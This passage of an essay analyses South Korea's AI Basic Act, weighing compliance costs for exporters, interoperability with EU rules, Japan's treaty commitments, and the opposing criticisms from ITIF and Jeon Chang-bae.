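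Companies in this position often build one product to the strictest standard. The law firm White & Case says that because several AI laws may apply at once, an international business may have to use a "highest common denominator" definition of AI. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider pattern, in which companies carry EU rules into other markets, the Brussels effect.

A light Korean law therefore saves the most money for companies with no European customers. A start-up still benefits, because it can test a product at home before paying for European compliance. But if it designs the product without logging or proper data records, adding them later may cost more than including them from the start. Established exporters save the least, and they are the companies most exposed to the global competition that Park and Yoo had in mind.

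Compatible rules may matter more to exporters than light regulation. In September 2024 the attorney Ko Hwan-gyeong argued that the Korean Act should be interoperable with foreign rules, starting with the definition of an AI system, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. For example, a company could design one chatbot notice and one machine-readable label to meet the transparency duties that already apply under both laws.

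### Who sets the global standard?

Global standards might also come from outside governments. In the iNews24 article that quotes Lee, an unnamed employee of a Korean model developer worried that safety norms designed around the frontier laboratories could become the de facto global standard and a new barrier for latecomers. The concern is plausible, because tests designed for a frontier laboratory's budget would be expensive for a company like Upstage, even if its models were much less dangerous. Kang Ba-rom of Selectstar, a company that tests AI, suggested that Korea develop evaluation data and criteria that are compatible with international ones but reflect Korean language, culture and industry. Lee made neither point. He advised consulting foreign systems for legal technology, and Korea can learn from other countries in this way without sharing common rules with them.

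Treaties are another route, and Japan has moved ahead of Korea by signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first international treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Signing it was an important reason Japan kept its place in the top tier of the 2026 index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that rates countries' AI policies by democratic values and basic rights, according to an article in 헤럴드경제. Korea fell to the second tier for the first time, though the article cautions against reading this as a verdict on Korean governance and calls the AI Basic Act an important achievement. Still, Japan outranked Korea on a rights-based index with a domestic law that imposes fewer duties on companies, so a government can apparently gain international standing through commitments abroad without first passing a strict law at home.

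### Too much regulation or too little?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has for years urged Korea to adopt lighter rules. In *Korea needs to slow down regulation, speed up support for AI*, its president, Atkinson (2023), wrote that governments were panicking over AI and that Europe was leading the rush to regulate. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) is more favourable to the Act than that history would suggest. It praises the Act's provisions on data, industrial clusters and training, but criticises its "blunt regulatory mandates".

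In the Korean edition, Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar object that the definition of AI is too broad and the obligations on research and development are too rigid. They argue that compute thresholds, labels and high-impact designation create paperwork without making companies more accountable. They also criticise the rules that give small firms priority, arguing that Korea needs scale to compete. This last objection poses a problem for anyone who wants the law to support industry, as Lee did in 2024, because supporting start-ups can conflict with supporting national champions. Their complaint about compute thresholds is weaker, because the Korean threshold is so high that few developers reach it.

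Jeon Chang-bae disagrees with Lee. He told Pressian that Korea regulates AI less than the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, and that the Act's penalties are weak compared with the EU's. He cited the American state laws, a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, and China's compulsory labels for deepfakes. He was speaking after students had used AI to cheat in Korea's national university entrance exam, and he blamed the government for the cheating because it had ignored repeated warnings.

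Jeon's claim goes too far as a description of the written law. Korea also requires labels for deepfakes, and its duties for high-impact AI apply nationwide, whereas his American examples are mostly state rules on narrower subjects, and a bill in Congress is not binding. His claim is better supported on penalties and on children, for whom the Korean Act has no chatbot rules like those he describes. One of the amendments that 안 lists would add children and teenagers to the groups that AI policy must protect, but that falls well short of limiting what a chatbot may tell them.

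Jeon and ITIF start from opposing positions but agree that the Act does too little to hold companies accountable. They disagree about the remedy, though Jeon's is milder than his criticism. He would start with voluntary guidelines and keep legal bans for serious abuses such as sexual deepfakes and killer robots, and he denies that this would hold companies back. In 2024, Lee was less willing than Jeon to rely on guidelines and wanted binding safety duties for high-risk AI.
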